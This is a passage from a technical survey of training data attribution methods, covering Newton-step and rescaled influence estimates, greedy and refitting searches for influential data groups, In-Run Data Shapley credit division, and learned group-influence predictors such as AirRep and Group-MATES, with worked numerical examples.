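The Newton step does not account for changes in the curvature as the parameters move, which the third derivatives measure. These changes matter in the running example, which uses logistic loss.

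| Change | First-order | Full second-order | Newton step | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 8 of 16 copies | −0.500 | −0.625 | −0.833 | −0.693 |
| Removing 1 of 2 copies | −0.500 | −0.625 | −0.600 | −0.693 |

In the first row, the removal brings the predicted probability closer to one half, where the loss curves more steeply, so the parameter moves less than the Newton step predicts. In the second row, the probability moves away from one half, so the parameter moves more than predicted. The full second-order estimate is closer than the Newton step in both rows, so a Newton step isn't always better than a short Taylor series. But one can also take another Newton step from the new parameters, which gives −0.696 for the first row.

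### How accurate one step is

Koh and colleagues bound the error of a single Newton step. The bound grows with the square of the number of removed examples, the square of the largest gradient, and how fast the Hessian changes with the parameters. It shrinks with the cube of the smallest curvature of the penalized loss. For squared loss, the Hessian doesn't depend on the parameters, so the bound is zero.

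In their experiments, the Newton estimates were much more accurate than this bound guarantees. They were close to the retraining results for three of four datasets, but the errors were larger for the hospital readmissions data. The bound is loose because penalties are small in practice, so it divides by the cube of a small number. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) calculate that bounds of this type can grow with the size of the dataset when the penalty is tuned for test loss.

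They prove a bound that depends on the loss only along the step and near its end. If the remaining loss has little slope where the step ends and curves upwards strongly enough around that point, its minimum must be nearby. In the logistic example, after the removal of 8 of the 16 copies, the slope at the end of the Newton step is 0.38, and the curvature is at least 2.6 everywhere within 0.2 of that point. The retrained parameter therefore can't be more than 0.15 away, and it is actually 0.14 away. Computing the bound requires no retraining and no assumption about distant parameter settings, where logistic loss becomes almost flat.

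Rubinstein and Hopkins also work out how the errors scale for logistic regression on $n$ examples with $d$ independent Gaussian features, when $k$ examples are removed and both $k$ and $d$ are well below $\sqrt n$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Removed group | Error of the Newton step | Gap between Newton and first-order |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |
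| Worst case | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

First-order influence must be less accurate than the Newton step wherever the gap is much larger than the Newton error. When there are far more features than removed examples, the gap is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton error for both kinds of group. When there are far more removed examples than features, the gap is still much larger for random groups. For worst-case groups, both quantities are of order $k^2/n^2$, so the result no longer guarantees that the Newton step is more accurate. Gaussian data also contain no near-duplicates, so even their worst-case group is milder than a cluster of copies.

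The Newton step takes more computation than first-order influence, which can reuse one solve with the original Hessian for every group. Removing a group changes the Hessian, so the Newton step needs a new solve each time. For linear and logistic models, one can reduce this to a system with one equation per removed example, but each group still needs its own solve. Koh and colleagues left MNIST and MultiNLI out of their Newton comparison for computational reasons. A group's Newton estimate also isn't the sum of its members' estimates, so one can't find the most influential group by ranking individual scores.

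### One Newton step per example

A compromise is to take a separate Newton step for each example and add up the results. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, estimate the parameters after a removal as

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rescaled}}=\hat\theta+\sum_{i\in S}(H-H_i)^{-1}g_i .$$

In a generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, the Newton step doesn't need a new inverse Hessian for every example. Each example adds curvature in only one direction, so the step reduces to the first-order shift divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage. For logistic regression, $h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability. The scores therefore take hardly longer to compute than first-order ones, and they are still additive.

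For linear regression, the rescaled score is Cook's exact formula for deleting one observation. In 2021, Kuschnig and colleagues proposed summing these exact effects to find influential groups in regressions. Rubinstein and Hopkins extend the idea to other losses and test it in models with many parameters, where leverages are large.

They trained logistic regression on sounds, three pairs of image classes, and emails. The datasets had 1,600 to 9,600 examples and 512 to 3,294 features. One dataset, of dog and fish images, had more features than examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, choosing some groups at random and others by similarity, and then retrained. The targets were test predictions, test loss, and the loss on the full training set, including the removed examples.

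The rescaled scores were close to the actual effects in almost every case and agreed with the full Newton step, while first-order influence was usually too small. On the images of cats and dogs, the rescaled scores stayed accurate, but first-order influence ranked the groups wrongly because its error depended on how a group had been chosen. The rescaled scores were visibly less accurate on the sounds, and on movie reviews when few training examples were left relative to the number of features.

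The advantage disappears when leverage is low. On the movie reviews, the two methods gave similar results once there were many more examples than features. On the dogs and fish, they gave similar results under a strong penalty.

These results partly answer Koh and colleagues' question about why summed first-order scores are too small yet rank groups well. Dividing by $1-h_i$ always makes a score larger, so scores without this correction are too small. If most examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

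Rubinstein and Hopkins also planted mislabelled copies of test images in the training data of a car-versus-truck classifier. First-order influence underestimated how much removing a planted image would change the prediction for the matching test image, and the rescaled score was much closer. Rescaling works best on problems like this because a single unusual example can have high leverage.

Rescaling works less well if an attacker plants the same image twice. Suppose one planted example in a linear regression has a leverage of 0.8. Its first-order score is 20% of the true effect of removing it, and its rescaled score is exact. With two copies, each has a leverage of 0.44, and their rescaled scores add up to 20% of the effect of removing both.

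### Why rescaling misses redundancy

The running example shows the same limit.

| Removed | First-order | Rescaled | Newton step | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of two | −0.222 | −0.267 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Sixteen copies of sixteen | −0.160 | −0.168 | −0.800 | −0.800 |

Rescaling corrects for an example's interaction with itself but not with its copies. In the exact formula for a group, the matrix $M$ has leverages on its diagonal and cross-leverages off it, and rescaling keeps only the diagonal. For $c$ exact copies, each with leverage $h$, the rescaled estimate is therefore $(1-ch)/(1-h)$ times the true effect.

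Adding copies weakens the correction because the copies share the leverage. With sixteen copies, each has a leverage of 0.05 and its score rises by only about 5%, although the sum of the scores needs to be five times as large. In the model with two separate parameters, the rescaled scores still rank the two copies above the sixteen.

The main theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* rules out strong redundancy by assumption. It bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the full Newton step, and one of its conditions is "cross-sample incoherence", which says that different examples must have small cross-leverages and that their gradients must overlap little. If $\delta$ is the largest cross-leverage and $h_{\max}$ the largest leverage, the theorem covers groups of at most

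$$k\le\frac{1-h_{\max}}{2\delta}$$

examples. Exact copies have a cross-leverage equal to their leverage, so the theorem can only cover copies whose combined leverage is below one half. In the case of the sixteen copies, it covers groups of up to nine. It does cover the removal of both copies in the smaller dataset, but there it only guarantees a gap below 0.375, which is more than the entire effect of 0.333. The actual gap is 0.067.

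The limit on group size is much higher for data without duplicates. For linear regression with independent Gaussian features, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the theorem covers groups of about $n/\sqrt d$ examples, whereas the bound for first-order influence in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* covers only about $n/d^2$. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, these limits are roughly 1,000 examples and one example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

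In their later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the summed rescaled scores by $n/(n-k)$. Removing a random group of $k$ examples reduces the curvature in every direction by a fraction of about $k/n$, and this factor corrects for that. When they removed random groups from Gaussian data with 65,536 examples and from the movie reviews, the doubly rescaled scores and the Newton step were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large groups.

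In the running example, the new factor changes the estimate for the sixteen copies from −0.168 to −0.842, close to the correct −0.800, but only because all inputs there have the same curvature. For the two copies it overshoots, giving −0.400. In real data, a cluster of near-duplicates usually supplies a share of the curvature in its own direction that is larger than its share of the examples, and a factor that depends only on the group's size can't correct for this. It also can't change the ranking of groups of the same size.

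### Searching for the most influential group

All these estimates are for a group that someone has already picked. Most influential subset selection means finding the group of at most $k$ examples whose removal changes the target most in a given direction. Trying every group is infeasible. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* gives the example of a study with 16,500 households, where checking every group of 16 at one second each would take over $10^{46}$ years.

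The usual shortcut is one-pass greedy selection, which scores every example once and takes the $k$ highest. Hu and colleagues prove that it can fail even in linear regression with exact scores for each example. In their constructions, a linear model fits every label perfectly except those of two points or two clusters of copies. By adjusting how far these labels are off, they can make the method select the wrong group.

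One of their proofs uses amplification. Removing a whole cluster multiplies the effect of a single copy by a factor that increases with leverage. If two clusters have equally many copies but different leverage, the one with the smaller single effects can therefore have the larger joint effect. The other uses cancellation, where the two highest-scoring examples partly undo each other's effects. Hu and colleagues show that a single non-zero cross-leverage, between the two displaced points, is enough to construct such a failure. If all cross-leverages are zero, selection by exact single effects always finds the best group.

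Repeated refitting, also called adaptive greedy selection, removes only the highest-scoring example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. The successive changes add up to the exact effect of removing the chosen group, because each one comes from a refitted model. In the running example, the procedure removes the sixteen copies one after another, and the changes sum to −0.800.

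The earlier five-point regression shows what refitting fixes and what it doesn't. The points were $(-2,-1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,4)$, and the target was the prediction at $x=0$. The task is now to lower this prediction as much as possible by removing two points.

| Method | Points removed | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with exact single effects | Last and first | −0.600 |
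| Repeated refitting | Last and second | −0.814 |
| Checking every pair | First and second | −1.267 |

The last and first points have the largest single effects, but these effects partly cancel. Refitting without the last point reveals this, so the procedure picks the second point next, instead of the first. However, the best pair is the first and second points, which are neighbours that mask each other.

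Hu and colleagues prove a result that fits this case. In their setting with cancellation, refitting finds the best group of at most two examples, provided that the best group contains the example with the largest single effect. After refitting without that example, another example's new score is positive exactly when removing it as well would increase the joint effect, and the new scores correctly rank the candidates for the group's second member. If no score is positive, the procedure stops at one example. The result doesn't extend to larger groups, and Hu and colleagues note that it isn't even clear how to define cancellation for them.

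### Choosing the wrong cluster

When the training data contains clusters of copies, refitting can make a mistake in the first step that later steps reinforce. Suppose a squared-loss model has two separate parameters and the target is their sum. The first parameter has four label-1 copies and one label-0 example, the second has four label-1 copies and four label-0 examples, and every input is 1. The aim is to lower the sum as much as possible by removing four examples. The table shows how much each successive removal would lower the sum if all removals came from the same cluster.

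| Removal | Cluster with one opposing example | Cluster with four opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| Second copy | 0.083 | 0.095 |
| Third copy | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| Fourth copy | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.800 | 0.500 |

Refitting starts with the cluster that has four opposing examples, because the first removal there gives a reduction of 0.071, compared with 0.050 in the other cluster. Each removal makes the next one in that cluster more valuable, while the other cluster stays at 0.050, so the procedure never switches. It ends with a reduction of 0.500, an exact figure, but the other cluster would have given 0.800. One-pass selection makes the same choice.

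If the clusters are known in advance, one Newton step per cluster gives both totals exactly and avoids the mistake. The harder problem is finding the relevant groups when nobody has labelled them.

The increasing values also explain why the standard guarantee for greedy methods doesn't apply. That guarantee requires a submodular objective, which has diminishing returns, but removing copies has increasing returns even though adding them has diminishing returns. Hu and colleagues study this more generally for the second-order estimate in linear regression. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that a dataset of $n$ examples has diminishing returns throughout is at most about $2^{-n/2}$.

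### How much refitting helped on real data

Hu and colleagues compared one-pass selection with repeated refitting on three datasets, with 50 test examples for each. They used linear regression on Concrete, which has 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, and logistic regression on 3,254 examples from Waveform, a collection of wave-like signals. They also trained a neural network with one hidden layer on 5,000 MNIST digits. Both methods used exact single effects for Concrete and first-order scores for the other two datasets.

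On Concrete and Waveform, as on the digits, refitting found groups with a larger average effect at every size. It also did better on more of the individual test examples in all three datasets. For the neural network, the result held across five random seeds, although the share of test examples on which refitting did better varied.

A synthetic regression showed more clearly where the gain came from. Its 1,000 examples included two clusters of 50 whose labels Hu and colleagues had shifted in opposite directions. The two methods did about equally well for groups of up to 50 examples, but refitting did clearly better for larger groups, probably because the original scores no longer showed which examples to remove next once the first cluster was gone.

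None of these experiments show how close refitting came to the best possible group, because finding that group would have required comparing all possible groups.

The linear regressions finished in under 20 seconds and the logistic regression in two minutes. The neural network's results vary between training runs, so Hu and colleagues averaged over five models. Removing 50 examples one at a time for each test example would then have required over 10,000 training runs. They therefore removed five examples per step and started each run from the previous parameters, which cut the number of passes over the data from 30 to 8 per run. The evaluation still took about 28 hours. Removing five at a time also brings back some of the original problem, because the examples in each batch are chosen without accounting for their interactions.

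### Dropping a few points to reverse a conclusion

Economists often want to know whether removing a few observations would reverse a study's conclusion. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* compares methods for checking this in linear regression, where the conclusion is the sign of a coefficient and the analyst may drop up to about 1% of the data.

In one test, 1,000 points follow a downward slope of about −1, and a single point at $(10^6, 10^6)$ pulls the fitted slope up to nearly +1. The exact effects of removing single points identify this outlier, but first-order influence does not, because the point's leverage is so close to 1 that the line passes almost exactly through it and leaves hardly any residual.

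Scoring each point by the exact effect of removing it alone fails when there are several such points. In the next test, 1,000 points again have a slope of about −1, but ten others lie far to the right and higher up, which makes the overall slope 0.52. Dropping those ten changes it to −0.99. Both one-pass methods chose a mixture of these ten points and ordinary ones, and the slope stayed positive. Repeated refitting chose exactly the ten, even with first-order scores, so in this case updating the scores mattered more than making each one exact.

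The paper also proves that the failure can be arbitrarily bad. In a regression through the origin, as two points move together further out along a line of slope 1, the sum of the exact effects of removing each one alone goes to zero, because either point can hold the slope near 1 without the other. The effect of removing both instead approaches the difference between 1 and the slope of the other data. For example, if the other data have a slope of −1 and a sum of squared inputs of 100, and both outlying points are at $(100,100)$, removing one of them lowers the slope by 0.01, and removing both lowers it by 1.99.

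The same thing happened in real data. In measurements of gene activity in 65,539 mouse cells, dropping 172 cells (0.26%) changes the slope between two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. Refitting found those 172 cells, but the one-pass methods couldn't reverse the sign even when they dropped 1% of the cells. In a sample of 340 house sales, dropping three houses changes whether a larger pool appears to raise or lower the price. Only refitting and some slower optimisation methods found those three.

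On simulated data with 75,000 observations and 50 variables, refitting with exact single effects took 76 seconds. The one-pass methods took less than a tenth of a second, and one of the optimisation methods took about an hour. Refitting with exact effects was the only method that passed every test. The paper reports failures for it only on deliberately constructed datasets.

This verdict is more favourable than Hu and colleagues' proofs might suggest, mainly because the question is easier. An analyst who learns that three observations can reverse a conclusion has reason to worry, even if a better search would have found two. The real-data tests may also make refitting look somewhat better than it is. In each of them, the only evidence that a small group could reverse the sign was that at least one method had found one, so a dataset on which every method failed would have looked robust.

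## Interactions during training and the division of credit

Taylor expansions and Newton steps start from a minimum of the training loss, and repeated refitting assumes that each new fit also reaches one. Deep networks rarely meet this condition. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and the random seed affects which of them a run ends up near. Where training stops, the Hessian often has some negative eigenvalues. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the standard corrections for this also move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to approximate.

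### Redundancy builds up during training

Stopping training early changes the interactions. In the running example, suppose gradient descent starts at $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.05 and uses all the data at every step. The table shows $\theta$ after training on the four label-0 examples plus one or two label-1 copies.

| Steps | One copy | Two copies | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0 |
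| 2 | 0.088 | 0.170 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.153 | 0.277 | −0.028 |
| 10 | 0.189 | 0.324 | −0.054 |
| Converged | 0.200 | 0.333 | −0.067 |

After one step the copies don't interact, because gradient descent computes both gradients at the same point and adds them. From the second step on, each copy has moved the parameter towards label 1, which shrinks the other copy's gradient. An interaction estimate that assumes convergence approximates the value in the last row, so it overstates the redundancy in a model trained for only five steps.

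Unrolled differentiation avoids this assumption by differentiating through the training run itself. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to one example's weight. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, update it alongside the model:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t-\eta_t\,g_t .$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the current batch's loss, and $g_t$ is the example's gradient, which appears only when the example is in the batch. The first term describes how later data gradually reduce the example's effect.

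Suppose a model's parameter starts at zero and the model trains on two label-1 copies, one after the other, with a learning rate of 0.2 and no other data. The parameter moves to 0.2 and then to 0.36. Each copy's unrolled score (its derivative) is 0.16, which is exactly how much the final parameter would fall without that copy. But the two scores sum to 0.32, while removing both copies lowers the parameter by 0.36. Summed unrolled scores therefore miss the interaction, just as summed influence functions do.

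### What influence functions estimate when training is random

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as one draw from a distribution over models. Attribution should then predict how removing data changes this distribution, rather than what one retrained model would look like.

Influence functions provably appear in this setting without assuming that the loss is convex. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. At a local minimum, the unrolled derivative approaches the usual influence formula plus a component along the flat directions of the loss, which depends on the history of the run. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the derivative should grow without limit. Influence functions can therefore approximate how each trained model would shift, even when different seeds lead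 to different minima.

The theorem also requires, among other things, that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions and that the non-zero curvatures not be arbitrarily small. In a test on the Concrete data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training, and the target function's gradient had almost no component in the flat directions.

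This view also makes the poor match between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining less damning. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, so differences between seeds can hide the effect unless it is averaged over many runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". But averaging can also hide real effects. In a small regression task, removing one point barely changed the mean prediction at a test input but made the predictions vary much more between runs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the distributional approach to large language models.

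The theorems cover only the first derivative, so they don't justify second-order terms. The component along flat directions contributes negligibly to the first-order effect, but it could matter at second order because moving along a flat direction can change the curvature in other directions.

Removing data can also change which minimum a training run finds, as may have happened in Basu and colleagues' neural-network test. A local expansion can't show this either. Suppose a cluster of near-duplicates teaches a feature, and fewer runs learn the feature at all without the cluster. The expansion only shifts each trained model slightly, so even if the shift is computed accurately, the share of runs near each minimum stays the same and the expansion misses the drop.

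Noise is also a bigger problem for interactions than for single effects. A single effect is the difference between two averages over seeds, while an interaction combines four. In the running example, the interaction is half the size of a single removal's effect. If the noise were the same for every dataset and all runs were independent, measuring the interaction would take eight times as many runs per dataset as measuring the single effect with the same relative precision.

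### Interactions within one training step

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each example contributed to the training run that actually took place. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the change in a validation loss at every step among the examples in that step's batch, then adds up each example's credit over the run. The method doesn't require retraining, and the model need not have reached a minimum of the training loss.

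Let $f$ be the validation loss. If only a subset $S$ of the batch had contributed to a step of plain gradient descent, the parameters would have moved by $-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i$. Expanding $f$ to second order around the current parameters gives the change in loss:

$$\Delta_t(S)\approx-\eta\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^\top g_i+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j\in S}g_i^\top(\nabla^2 f)\,g_j .$$

Within a single step, the parameter shift is exactly the sum of the examples' contributions, so there is no parameter-response term and examples interact only through the curvature of the target. The quadratic term has the same form as Heo and colleagues' pair score, with $-\eta g_i$ in place of the influence-function shift $-H^{-1}g_i$.

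To divide the change, Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value, here the change in loss when an example joins the batch, averaged over all possible orders of joining. The linear part is the same in every order. The joint term for a pair, $\eta^2 g_i^\top(\nabla^2 f)g_j$, appears when the later of the two joins. Each example is the later one in half of the orders, so each receives half of the term. The credit of example $i$ is therefore

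$$c_i=-\eta\,\nabla f^\top g_i+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^\top(\nabla^2 f)\sum_{j\in B}g_j ,$$

where $B$ is the whole batch. The first-order part is the idealised TracIn score. The second-order part shrinks the credit of an example whose gradient agrees with the rest of the batch in directions where the validation loss curves upwards.

The model trained on two copies of an example with label 1 shows the effect. Let the validation loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and define credit as the decrease in this loss.

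| Training data | Credit of copy A | Credit of copy B | Total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A alone | 0.180 | – | 0.180 |
| Both in one batch | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| A, then B in the next batch | 0.180 | 0.115 | 0.295 |

When the copies share a batch, each would get a first-order credit of 0.200, for a total of 0.400. The interaction term lowers the total to the true 0.320 and splits it equally, so each copy gets 0.160. When the copies are in separate batches, there is no interaction term between them. Copy B gets less credit only because copy A came first and had already reduced B's gradient, so reversing the order would swap their credit.

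Wang and colleagues say that many similar copies in the training set lower an example's credit through the interaction term. However, the sum in the formula covers only the current batch. They used batches of 16 and ranked about 320,000 pieces of text. If a text has one near-duplicate in this pool and the batches are random, the two share a batch about once in every 21,000 times the text is used. The term can therefore capture very little of the redundancy in such a dataset.

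### Computing the credit during one run

Storing a separate gradient for every example would make training far slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the "ghost dot-product". In a linear layer with one input vector per example, the gradient for the weights is the outer product of that input, $a_i$, and the error signal that backpropagation sends to the layer, $b_i$. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore

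$$(a_i^\top a_j)\,(b_i^\top b_j).$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two inner products of 1,000-entry vectors replace one inner product of million-entry vectors. Backpropagation computes the shorter vectors anyway, so adding the validation example to the batch yields all the first-order scores in the same pass that updates the model. The second-order term uses the product of the validation Hessian and the batch's total gradient, which is the same for every member of the batch, so computing it takes only one extra backward pass per step.

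Wang and colleagues tested the method while training GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large text collection.

| | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Close to normal | About twice normal |
| Typical error for one step, learning rate 0.001 | Under 5% | Under 2% |
| Typical error for one step, learning rate 0.0001 | Under 10% | Under 4% |
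| Rank of the source text for a heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Rank of the source text for a new text on a similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 |

The error rows compare the estimated and actual changes in loss for random subsets of a batch, after discarding the 20% most extreme cases. They support the Taylor expansion of a single step, but they don't test whether the scores predict the result of retraining. (The relative error is larger at the lower learning rate because the change in loss is then tiny.)

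For the rank rows, GPT-4 rewrote training texts to different degrees, and Wang and colleagues checked how highly each method ranked the original among all 320,000. Both versions of In-Run Data Shapley did better than influence functions, which gave average ranks of 39.3 and 292, but the second-order term hardly changed the result. It also made little difference to data cleaning. With either version, a model retrained without the texts that had negative scores reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores.

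The small effect isn't surprising. The interaction term contains the square of the learning rate, and the learning rate never exceeded 0.0006 in the main run. Near-duplicates also rarely shared a batch. Neither test focused specifically on redundant data, so the term might matter more with larger batches or repeated text.

The scores also assume plain gradient steps, while the actual run used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the update for each parameter. Wang and colleagues treat plain gradient descent as a proxy for such optimizers. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this mismatch and notes that the original method does not extend directly to Adam, on which AdamW is based.

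The validation data must also exist before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) describes as a key limitation. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them later.

### Dividing credit differs from predicting a removal

The Shapley value can also divide the effect of full training runs. In the running example, the four label-0 examples stay fixed, and the total effect of the two label-1 copies is divided between them. The first copy added raises the parameter by 0.200, and the second raises it by 0.133. Averaged over the two possible orders, the Shapley value assigns each copy 0.167.

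| Score for one of the two copies | Value |
|---|---|
| First-order influence with both copies present | 0.111 |
| Actual effect of removing one | 0.133 |
| Shapley value | 0.167 |
| Actual effect of adding the first | 0.200 |
| First-order influence before adding either | 0.250 |

Each of the two copies has a Shapley value of 0.167, and together they sum to 0.333, the exact effect of the pair. Shapley values sum to the total effect by construction, which doesn't make them good predictions of other changes. Removing one copy lowers the parameter by only 0.133. With sixteen copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.05, so the values for eight of them sum to 0.40, but removing those eight lowers the parameter by only 0.133.

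Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Predicting the result of deleting a group of data requires the actual effect for that group, but dividing payment among data owners requires shares that add up to the total. Shapley values provide such shares, unlike leave-one-out effects.

In-Run Data Shapley is further from predicting the effect of removing data, because it assigns credit over the course of one training run. For a mathematical validation text, general web pages received positive credit in the first iterations, then negative credit, and eventually almost none. These changes describe how the model learned, and a single deletion effect at the end of training does not show them.

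Wang and colleagues conclude from their paraphrase test that training data can deserve payment even when the model's output shares no wording with it, since a text about a musician still ranked near the top for a new story about a different musician. The high rank shows that training on the text moved the parameters in a direction that helped with the story. But a model trained without the text might have done just as well, because it might have learned the same things from other texts about musicians.

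### Copying data to gain credit

Shapley values give identical examples identical credit, so an owner can gain by submitting the same data more than once. Suppose owners A and B each hold one label-1 copy in the running example, and each receives 0.167. If A submits a second copy, the fitted parameter becomes 3/7 and each of the three copies receives 0.143. A's total rises to 0.286 and B's falls to 0.143.

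In-Run Data Shapley has the same problem. In the earlier batch with both copies, adding another copy of A's data raises A's credit from 0.160 to 0.280 and lowers B's from 0.160 to 0.140.

The objection is strongest when the extra copies teach the model nothing. If any one copy is enough for the model to learn the material, an owner with $k$ of the $k+1$ copies receives a share of $k/(k+1)$. An owner with nine of ten copies would receive 90% of the credit while adding no more value than a single copy would.

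Treating each owner as a single participant solves this extreme case, and each owner then receives half. It doesn't solve the running example, where A would still receive 0.281 for two copies, because the second copy moves the parameter. Removing duplicates before training would help there, but near-duplicates are harder to catch. An owner could also register under several names to avoid being treated as one participant.

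Wang and colleagues cite a "replication robust" alternative by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), which values a data source by its diversity instead of its effect on a trained model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, raise the broader concern that Shapley valuations depend on many decisions that have little to do with the learning task. One such decision is whether to count examples or owners as participants, and the calculations above show that it can change who receives a large share of the money.

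### Learning group effects from examples

One can also train a separate model to predict interactions instead of deriving them from curvature. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) took an early step in this direction by proposing to simulate training runs. In the two-copy example, a simulator can represent the redundancy with a single factor, because each step on one copy multiplies the remaining validation loss by 0.64. This factor predicts the loss after any sequence of copies, which a sum of fixed scores can't do.

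Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, instead learn to predict the final result for a group. Their method, AirRep, uses a small text encoder $e$ to turn each example into a vector of 384 numbers. For a test example $x$, the score of a group is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,e(x)^\top e(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|e(x)^\top e(z_i)|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|e(x)^\top e(z_j)|}.$$

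The weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1 and are largest for the training examples $z_i$ most relevant to $x$. Sun and colleagues call this attention pooling. To train the encoder, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, separately on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples. The encoder learned to rank the subsets by how well the resulting models predicted held-out examples.

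AirRep's linear datamodeling score averaged 0.262 across four datasets, compared with 0.185 for the best gradient-based method, which stored 48 times as many numbers per example. The trained encoder scored only 0.198 without attention pooling. Adding the pooling to existing scores without training the encoder helped very little.

The gain from pooling shows that a plain average is a poor way to combine scores, but not that AirRep detects redundancy. The weights depend only on how similar each training example is to the test example, so AirRep treats two near-duplicates the same as two unrelated examples that are equally similar to the test example. Sun and colleagues connect their pooling to higher-order influence functions, which also weight each example. But those weights depend on how well an example's gradient agrees with the rest of the group, which AirRep's pooling does not use.

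The training subsets may have contained little information about duplicates. Sun and colleagues drew 100 subsets from each pool of 100,000 examples, so any given pair had about a 1% chance of appearing together in at least one. Their data-selection test also ranked examples one by one and kept the best 1,000, so it didn't use the pooling.

AirRep's main advantage is speed. Even counting the time to make the training data and train a smaller version from scratch, Sun and colleagues found that AirRep took less computation than a gradient-based method with vectors of comparable size once there were more than about 475,000 examples to score. At that break-even point, both methods had used 5.6 GPU-hours. An encoder trained on results from the smallest Qwen2.5 model also worked well for Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

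Similarity between training examples enters directly in Group-MATES, a method for choosing pretraining data that Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, developed. They take a partly trained language model, train it on one text and then another, and measure the change in a reference loss. A smaller model learns to predict this change for a pair as

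$$v_1+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\text{sim}(1,2)}{\beta}\Big)v_2 ,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the predicted effects of the two texts on their own, and sim is their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1 and change during training. At the starting values, an exact duplicate adds nothing, an unrelated text counts in full, and a text with the opposite representation counts double.

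Texts paired at random are mostly unrelated, so Yu and colleagues also collect pairs that are especially similar or dissimilar. The method then builds the training set one text at a time by adding up the predictions for pairs, which leaves out interactions among three or more texts. To save computation, it clusters the texts first and ignores interactions between clusters.

They tested the selected data on DCLM, a benchmark for pretraining data. The scores below average 22 tasks.

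| Model size | Random selection | MATES (individual scores) | Group-MATES | Share of compute spent on selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.235 | 12.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.295 | 0.303 | 0.307 | 6.7% |

For the smaller model, Group-MATES scored 10% higher than random selection and almost 6% higher than MATES. For the larger model, the gains were about 4% and 1%. Each method has only one score, so the 1% gap could easily come from the random seed. The DCLM pool had also already been deduplicated and filtered for quality, so these results provide little evidence about heavily duplicated data, where a similarity penalty should help most.

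A later version of the work, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, measures the effects along sampled training trajectories. This brings the measurements closer to actual pretraining, where a text's value depends on what the model has already learned.

Methods limited to pairs still struggle with large clusters. Let $x_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. If any one of ten interchangeable examples teaches the model everything, the outcome is

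$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-x_i).$$

Multiplying this out gives 1,023 terms, one for every non-empty group of examples, but the original expression contains only a constant and one product. Heidari and colleagues prove that redundant and complementary groups can have this kind of compact structure. Their 2026 tensor network predictors use it to avoid a separate coefficient for every interaction, but fitting the predictors still requires models trained on many subsets of the data. Heo and colleagues used their formula to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B without such a collection of models.
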